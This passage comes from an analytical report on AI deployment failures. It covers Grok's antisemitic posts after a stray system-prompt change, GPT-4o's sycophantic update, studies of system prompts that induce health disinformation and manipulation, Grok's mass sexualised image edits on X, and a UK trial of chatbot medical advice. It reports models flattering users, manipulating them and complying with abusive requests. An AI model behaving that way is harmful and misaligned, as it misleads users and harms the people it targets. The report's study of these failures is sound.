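These measures did not prevent the July incident. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending the politically correct and did not find it. The prompt on GitHub on 8 July differed from the one in use. This is consistent with xAI's account of an accident in the code, but it means that a company publishing prompts by hand can disclose only the instructions it knows it is running. Willison suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. After the incident, xAI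 deleted the stray block, tested the fix by simulating the threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour, and added further checks before release.

### GPT-4o's flattery was a change to the model

On 25 April 2025, three weeks before the May episode, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version's replies were geared to pleasing users, through flattery and also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The fault arose in training. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on a machine-learning forum, explains that several changes, including a new signal based on user feedback, had together weakened the main reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to raise. Automated tests and a limited user trial had looked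 good, but expert testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly off".

This case is not evidence that interfaces matter, because the weights changed. To users, it looked much like what happened with Grok, since a model with the same name in the same window behaved differently from the week before. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that people may attribute behavior caused by a system prompt to the model, because they can't see when the prompt changes.

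Outsiders can at least detect that something has changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same open questions in two batches, converted the answers to numerical summaries of their meaning, and tested whether the batches differed by more than chance. With Grok 4's real system prompt as the starting point, the method correctly classified all 50 test pairs as changed or unchanged. But it assumes that the model stays fixed, and an update to the weights could produce the same result as a changed prompt, so the test could not have distinguished the April case from the July one.

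### Would the model have done this without the instructions?

The ideal test would run the July model through the API on the same threads, with and without the stray block of instructions. xAI must have done something close to this to identify three lines, but it published no results. It says that no other service using a Grok model was affected, which supports its account, though failures in private software rarely become public.

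New York Times journalists ran the closest public approximation to a controlled test of Grok's instructions. They put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, swapping in the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. Grok's business version, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave far more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompts steered Grok's answers imprecisely. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*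 (2025).

The instructions clearly shifted Grok's politics. But the Times tested published prompts with survey questions, not the stray block of instructions with hateful threads, so its result applies to the antisemitic posts only by analogy. The end of the incident doesn't show that the instructions caused those posts either, because PolitiFact reports that xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it switched the bot off. Grok 4 also briefly gave its surname as "MechaHitler". Willison relays xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the jokes about its predecessor. xAI fixed this with another edit to the prompt.

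*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so nobody outside the company can now run the missing test. Given ordinary single questions and no added instructions, the model very probably would not have praised Hitler and would have passed a safety test of that kind. How it would have answered the hostile threads without the block is unknown.

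xAI did not rely on such tests alone. By its own account it normally tests the model first and then the whole bot, with its system prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. The July change came through code upstream of the bot, after those tests, and a test of a product covers only the version that somebody tested.

### How far system prompts move harmful output

Controlled studies give a better idea of size than any single incident. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt across 13 models, which gave 2.4 million usable responses. They borrowed a method from psychology that separates two reasons why a model might refuse more often. It may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. If H is the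 share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, FA the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

reluctance to refuse: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The table gives the share of the variation in each measure that a factor accounts for, once the other factors are set aside.

| Factor | Discrimination | Reluctance to refuse |
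|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| What the system prompt gives priority to | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| How precisely the prompt is worded | 0.01 (could be chance) | 0.19 |

Prompts that put refusing first gave an average c of 0.302, against 0.553 for prompts that put answering first. With the refusal-first prompts, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. The effect is moderate, and the choice of model matters much more. Some of the gap between models may come from the test itself, because the three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests each while the others answered 850. All the prompts in the study were sensible, and none told a model to offend anybody.

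Malicious instructions can have a much larger effect. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used the APIs of five models to give them system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a convincing scientific tone. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Four of the models produced disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers. The study did not test the models without these instructions, but their answers do not normally include claims that HIV is airborne.

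Changing a model's instructions can make it produce more harmful text without measurably increasing harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers measured both with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, under two system prompts. One told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other omitted that instruction and forbade deception. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second, but participants' opinions and willingness to act on them did not differ significantly between the two. In conversations about investments and health, the manipulative prompt had a larger effect on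 some measures, though not on most.

A prompt can therefore more than triple the amount of manipulative text without detectably changing what readers believe. This is only limited reassurance about Grok, because a post that praises Hitler can hurt the people it targets even if it persuades no one.

### The model's share of the blame

The three lines that xAI blamed are mild. Plenty of companies want a chatbot that sounds human and matches the mood of a conversation, and a well-trained model should be able to do that without joining in with neo-Nazis. Musk came close to conceding this when he wrote, in a post quoted by The Decoder, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". The health study also suggests that the model matters as well as its instructions, because identical instructions produced disinformation in every answer from four models but in fewer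 than half from the fifth. Grok also did badly in tests run between August and October 2025, after xAI had removed the block. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave it 21 points for recognising antisemitism and other extremism, the lowest score of six models, while Claude got the highest, 80, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*.

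This objection is right about the model, but it explains how extreme the posts were, while xAI's account explains their timing. If the company's description is accurate, the weights were the same on 6 July as on 8 July, so they cannot explain why the posts surged when they did. The model's low resistance can explain why such ordinary instructions had such an extreme result. Given the same mistaken instructions, a more resistant model would have produced only a few rude replies. This resistance is a property of the model, but it isn't capability in the sense that benchmarks usually measure, and a model can score very well on mathematics and coding without it.

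The model also had this weakness before the accident. Any developer with access to it could have put those three lines in a system prompt and given the model hostile posts, and the replies would have gone wherever that developer's software sent them.

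## The image-edit button on X

Grok can reply to posts on X with pictures as well as text. Around New Year 2026, users got its account to publish millions of sexualised images in under two weeks, many of them altered photographs of real women and some of children. News reports often attributed this to a new image-editing button. Grok had been able to make such edits for months before the button appeared, which suggests that the interface raised the risk from an unchanged model, but the dates and image counts make this less clear.

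### What Grok could already do in 2025

By April 2025, X's mobile app let people use Grok to edit pictures in anyone's posts, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). The option was in a menu that appeared when someone pressed and held a picture, where it was easy to miss.

In May 2025, people replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok's public account to remove the women's clothes, and it posted edited pictures of them in underwear or bikinis in the same thread. It refused requests for full nudity. Gizmodo reporter Newcombe wrote that dozens of users seemed to be doing this. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted that Grok began to turn down such requests after the technology site 404 Media reported the practice. In August, however, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" meant for sexual content, according to TechSpot.

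Well before December, users could have Grok edit a stranger's photograph and publish the result under the original post without leaving X. The main limit was which requests Grok refused, and xAI had already changed that more than once.

### From the launch to the surge

The button was live by 24 December, though sources give different launch dates. The best evidence is a user's complaint about the feature from that day, reproduced in PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), which dates Musk's post 25 December. Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026), a running timeline at Futurism, puts Musk's announcement on 24 December. The magazine Holyrood gives 29 December, but that is the first day covered by a later count of the images.

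The button mainly made Grok's image editing more visible. On X's website, an "Edit Image" icon appeared whenever someone moved the mouse over a picture. Clicking it opened a text box, and Grok returned the edited picture within seconds. The feature was on by default for every picture on X, with no way to opt out, and X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures. Roboin predicted that the added visibility would lead more people to use the function.

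The surge came a week later. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, a 14-fold increase from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Requests peaked on 2 January.

The button was available for at least seven of the nine days covered by the lower count, so its arrival alone did not produce millions of images. Misuse was also growing before the launch. Harrison Dupré cites an analysis that found that between 20 and 22 December, more users were getting around Grok's limits by asking for a revealing picture and then immediately asking for a more explicit one. According to that timeline, the trend took off between 28 and 31 December.

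The published figures also don't show how many of the images came from the button. The Times counted pictures posted by Grok's own account, which people can get by tagging the account in a written reply, as they did in May. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that edits made with the button also appeared as replies, so the count may include some of them.

### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales to 3,002,712 across the full total and is the basis for the headline figure of 3 million in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images (about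 0.5%) that probably showed children, which scales to an estimated 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these figures.

Because the sample is so large, the main estimate has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging from a picture whether someone is under 18 adds uncertainty.

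The classifier also made mistakes. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall (R), the share of sexualised images that the classifier flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 95%, the false alarms and misses would cancel out and the total would be about right. With 91% precision and 99% recall, the F1 score would be almost the same, but the total would be about 9% too high. The true count would still be more than 2.7 million images.

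CCDH's definition of "sexualised" matters more than these errors. It counted an image if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The count would therefore include images of people who were already wearing swimsuits in the original photographs, and bikini pictures that people requested of themselves. The AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although CCDH did not test for consent.

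One small study did look at prompts. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected 1,625 requests for abusive images in early January. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that 72% of them concerned images of women. Because CIR collected only abusive requests, the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all requests were abusive.

Two other counts used different methods. The Times ran 525,000 of Grok's images from 1 to 7 January through one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the account's output over 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

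| | CCDH | New York Times | Genevieve Oh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Suggestive or "nudifying" images |
| Share of Grok's images | 65% | At least 41% | 85% |
| Estimated number | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | 6,700 an hour |
| Average per day | 273,000 | 200,000 | 161,000 |

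The Times figure is lower partly because it covers only women and partly because the reporters chose a cautious estimate. The three counts are fairly similar in scale, given how much their definitions differ. None of them includes a comparable figure for the weeks before the button, so although the total number of images rose 14-fold, we don't know how much the number of sexualised images rose.

### Why so many people did it

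Before X added its image-edit button, people could already save someone's photograph, upload it to an image generator and ask for changes. 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) observes that X reduced this process to one click. Several small obstacles together can stop many people. Suppose that making and posting such an image takes four steps, and half the people who reach each step give up there. One in 16 finishes. With three steps removed, half finish, which is eight times as many, although the model and the number of people who had the idea are the same.

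On X, the victim's photograph was already on the screen, and a user could alter it with a few ordinary words, without any skill in editing software or prompt writing. People who would never have searched for a tool to undress a stranger came across one while reading their feed.

When a user sent a request to Grok's account, Grok also posted the result automatically, often directly beneath the original, where the woman in the photograph and her followers would see it. With a private tool, the user has to decide separately to post the picture, under their own name or a false one. Posting images this way probably increased the harm each one did as well as the number of images.

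Other users reading the thread could see both the request and the picture, so they learned that Grok would comply and which words worked. Many then tried it themselves. Harrison Dupré notes that many of the incidents took place in long threads that became more explicit as they went on. A habit can't spread this way in a private app. Imitation could also explain the week's delay, since a practice that doubles every day or so looks small for several days before it becomes very large.

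Although the button made editing easier to find, this mechanism depends more on Grok's public account, where everyone could see other people editing images.

### Other explanations

Musk's own posts are the strongest alternative to the button as an explanation for the timing. On 31 December he shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and Conger and colleagues report that interest surged that day. The post showed a huge audience what Grok could do, and because it came from the company's owner, it made such pictures look like an approved joke. Many people were also on holiday and had time to join in.

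But the rise seems to have begun slightly earlier. CCDH's total of 4.6 million covers two more days than the Times total of 4.4 million. If both counted images in the same way, the difference implies about 120,000 to 220,000 images for 29 and 30 December, at least twice the daily rate of the week before. Musk probably accelerated a rise that had already begun. Overall activity on X was also high, and its head of product claimed record engagement in early January, but a general increase in traffic can't account for a 14-fold rise.

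Weak safeguards were clearly a cause too. OpenAI and Google had much stricter rules about what their chatbots would produce, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review. Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early January post in which Grok itself said there had been "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's account of its own faults is poor evidence. If Grok had refused these requests as it did in late May, people would have used the button mostly for harmless edits, such as adding two children to a photograph of a couple, as a user does in the video that Musk shared.

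But the surge to millions of images needed easy access as well as weak safeguards. In early May, Grok complied with similar requests, yet journalists found only dozens of people making them.

X also had many users willing to misuse the tool. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) argues that the episode continued years of abuse on the platform. That history helps explain why it happened on X rather than elsewhere, but not why it happened when it did, since these users were already there in November.

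A model update is harder to rule out. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, from an AI newsletter, identifies Grok's image model as Aurora. Coverage at the time attributes the surge to the button, Musk and the missing safeguards, not to a new version of the model. But xAI could have changed the model without announcing it, and an update or a loosened filter would fit the reports that more users were getting round Grok's limits from 20 December, before the button appeared. The model may also have improved between May and December, so comparing those months does not isolate the effect of the interface.

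### What happened when X took the feature away

If easy access caused the flood of images, restricting access should have reduced it, even with the same model. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ, probably because of time zones), X limited image requests on the platform to paying users but did not yet change what Grok would agree to make. Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly.

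This is some of the best evidence in the episode that access mattered, because the change affected who could request edits and apparently nothing else. The investigations that several governments had opened by then could also have contributed to the fall, as could Musk's threat of consequences for people who made illegal content. Paying also leaves a record of who the user is, which may have deterred people who could easily afford it.

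The surge may have eased before X restricted anything. If Oh's hourly count and 85% share are both right, Grok posted about 190,000 images of all kinds on 5 to 6 January, about 40% of the daily average in the Times data. The other possibility is that Oh's count missed many images.

Lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Paying users could still make such images, and Grok's separate website still produced them for free.

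On 14 January X went further and blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The local news site South West Londoner cites a Guardian investigation that found Grok still responding to requests to remove clothing. Some images from before the block also stayed up. CCDH found that 29 of the 101 images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

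The block did not cover Grok's own app and website. Reporters found on 15 January that both still made nude pictures of real people, and the Times reported a week later that they still allowed sexual content in private. Grok therefore kept the ability that caused the trouble, but the same request could succeed or fail depending on where someone typed it. X had probably changed the software around the model rather than the model itself.

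We don't know how many people moved from X to the app. The published counts cover only public posts, so private images could increase while the counts fall. Private use can also cause harm. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. IWF's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that people on a dark web forum boasted of having used the tool, and restricting the public account would not have stopped them.

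### Older tools with less reach

"Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, existed for years before the surge on X. They were more capable of producing full nudity than Grok's public account, because that is their purpose and Grok's account had at least sometimes refused to do it. But CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, believes they lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

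Conger and colleagues compare X with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people. In nine days, Grok posted at least 40 times as many sexualised images of women as the forum had videos. Comparing counts understates the forum's harm, because a video takes more work to make than a picture and can be far more explicit than a bikini edit. Still, Grok caused the larger outbreak even though specialised tools could make more explicit images, which suggests that the risk depends on more than how explicit a tool's images can be.

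### Whether the law targets a model, a feature or a platform

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X as a platform on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. According to the law firm Katten, the Act treats AI-generated content that users share on a social network the same as content made by people. A chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. British law can therefore treat the same model differently depending on the product around it.

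The case is still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from pornography, without making a finding on them, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a planned audit in February and March in which Ofcom staff would use Grok on X through Ofcom's own accounts and devices.

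The European Commission's case deals more directly with the feature. On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation concerns whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions into X. This is close to a question about the interface, because Grok already existed and the alleged failure lies in how X connected it to a social network.

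Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have considered the chatbot a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that it was either part of X or a related system, and belonged in the reports either way. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

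The EU has also amended its AI Act. Belgium's digital minister and others called the change the "Grok amendment" while governments were negotiating it, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

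A provider breaks the ban if it sells or launches a system intended for such images. It also breaks the ban if the system's design, training, capabilities or "user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An edit button is a user-facing functionality, so a regulator can consider it alongside the model. The regulation's preamble says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to make or alter images, so the ban applies to products without adequate safeguards rather than to the capability itself.

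Enforcement may be slow in some countries. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The ban also leaves out much of what happened on X. For adults, it excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or explicit activity. A system that puts a stranger in an ordinary bikini without her consent is outside the ban, although CCDH would count every such picture as sexualised.

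## Medical advice from chatbots to the public

Users on X needed only a few ordinary words to get a harmful picture from Grok. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often have the opposite problem. The model could give them a useful answer, but they fail to get it, or they get it and choose something else. A British trial measured how much useful advice is lost this way.

### A trial with 1,298 people

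In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots, help people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

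Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited adults in the UK through an online panel and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chat window connected to one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also tested the models without participants by giving them the full text of the scenarios.

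| | Model alone (average) | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 34.5% at most | 47.0% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 44.2% at most | No significant difference from model users |

The control group's 47.0% comes from the study's 2025 preprint, which VentureBeat quotes, and it fits the published result that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. VentureBeat wrongly reports this as "76% more likely". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the control group succeeded about 40% more often. So the models' uplift was negative for naming a condition and roughly zero for choosing care.

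Choosing the right level of care probably matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition, where the trial found the 60-point gap that most coverage led with. The gap in choosing the level of care was much smaller, partly because the models did badly on their own. Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Llama 3's score was not significantly better than that of the people using it. All four groups of participants, including the control group, tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

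The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists five has more chances to be right. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose answers the researchers scored in the same way.

### Where the information went missing

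One participant with a gallstones scenario used Command R+. The first message, which VentureBeat reproduces, began "I get severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" and added that the pain could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway. It left out where in the abdomen the pain was and how often it came, although the participant had those details on the screen. Bean and colleagues also list severity as missing, although the message calls the pains severe.

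Command R+ suggested indigestion, a reasonable guess from a message about stomach pain and a takeaway. But fatty food can also trigger gallstone pain, and asking where it hurt might have distinguished the two. The participant's first message left out that detail, the model didn't ask for it, and the participant, who had no reason to doubt the suggestion, gave indigestion as the final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user described more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

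In the trial's best-known example, two people described the brain bleed to GPT-4o, both mentioning a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help at once. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, which could be fatal for someone with a bleed.

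Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so alike. But the word "suddenly" matters medically, since sudden onset is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed. The stiff neck, which both users had reported, was also a warning sign. The biostatistician Lumley (2026) makes a fairer criticism of the model in *Medical chatbots* when he points out that doctors learn which questions to ask people who don't know what is relevant.

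The models made mistakes that users did not cause. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In another two, it focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, a model gave the user part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though everyone in the trial lived in the UK.

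The figures suggest that poor prompts, roughly the explanation given in the Science News subheading, were the smaller part of the problem. More accuracy was lost after a chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition than before. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned one 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. The average of about 69% is some 26 points below the models' score when tested alone. The rate for users' final answers was at least another 34 points lower.

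Users had to pick from a mixture of good and bad suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, so users did little better than someone choosing from the models' suggestions at random. Some users limited what they could learn by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back symptoms on purpose and used them later to check the model's suggestions, a sensible test that few patients would think of.

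### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. The models' scores were higher than those of the people using them in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, the exam score was above 80% and the user score was below 20%.

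An exam question has already done the patient's part of the work. Someone has chosen the relevant facts and written them down in medical language, with a set of possible answers underneath. A model can get full marks without noticing that a fact is missing, asking for it, or explaining the answer so that a worried person acts on it. Some of the weak relationship between exam and user scores could also be noise, since only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten the brain bleed. But a larger exam would still leave out the conversation. (Trials with biology novices have found a similar gap between what a model scores and what its users achieve.)

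Tests with simulated patients do include a conversation, and many developers use them because they are cheap. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the scenarios and had it consult the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants.

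The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas real people varied. If the simulations were perfect, plotting the human results against the simulated ones would give a slope of 1, so a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients would also be 10 points easier for people. The actual slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing care, and for naming conditions they were about zero for two models and slightly negative for the third. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give no reason to trust the simulations.

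The likely explanation is that language models communicate very well with each other. A model can restate a long description without leaving much out, and it processes the whole reply. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior researcher, says in the Oxford press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that many AI evaluations fail to measure what they are supposed to. His group found this in separate work on benchmarks.

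### The limits of the comparison

Bean and colleagues compared models working alone with people using the same models, so a difference in the models can't explain the fall in scores. This is good evidence that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what the public will get from a product. It is only indirect evidence about interface design, because people used all three models through the same kind of chat window. The trial didn't test whether a form, a list of questions or a clearer layout would have helped.

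The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to role-play. Someone with real abdominal pain knows where it hurts without having to read it, and has more reason to be careful. But pain and fear also make people worse at explaining themselves. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found the same weakness in real health conversations with chatbots, where users may unintentionally leave out context and get misleading answers as a result.

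By late 2026 the three models were more than two years old. Newer models score higher on medical benchmarks, but a model that already names a relevant condition 95% of the time from a full description can't improve much at that task, so any large improvement would have to come from better conversations with users.

### Models that lead the questioning

Doctors have long relied on conversation for most diagnoses. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that relies on what the user volunteers misses much of the information a doctor would get by asking questions.

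*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested the effect of having the model lead the interview instead of the user. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit health app users with real symptoms to one of five sets of instructions for Gemini, Google's model. The first set let the user lead, as in an ordinary chatbot. Two told the model to work through the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the pain began and what makes it worse. The last two let it choose its own questions over several turns. Some participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers checked whether it was among the model's top five suggestions.

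All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.6% on average. The two versions with standard questions included the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the two with free questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main difference between the groups was the system prompt, where a few lines of instructions drew out much of what users would otherwise have left out. The study therefore comes much closer than the British trial to isolating the effect of an interface.

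But the score rates only the model's list. It does not measure whether people believed the right suggestion or went to the right place, which is where the British participants lost the most. A list of five guesses is also more likely to include the right diagnosis than a list of one or two. Only about 9% of the participants reported a usable diagnosis, and roughly a third of the 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If the longer interviews drove away impatient users, the groups may no longer have been quite alike. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was an old model by the end of 2026.

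By default, newer models often still don't ask about past illnesses. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.5 on simulated patients built from health records, found that this was the main gap in the information most models collected. DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask in 95% of cases, and several others in 62% to 69%. The British results are a reason to be cautious about findings from simulated patients, but a model's failure to ask doesn't depend on the patient being realistic. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues, however, that some apparent failures of health chatbots come from the way testers put the questions.

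In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google-linked study that Breda and colleagues drew on, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered straight away. Ten people is very few, but the result suggests that patients do not insist on the user-led format.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed for products that include questions for the user, at least in the information the model receives. It is much less clear whether the gap has narrowed in what people then do.

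### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in the British trial often ignored correct suggestions, whereas people in another set of experiments accepted wrong ones. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

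In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked for advice slightly less often and were right slightly more often, but they still declined only 2% of questions with AI available, compared with 21% without it.

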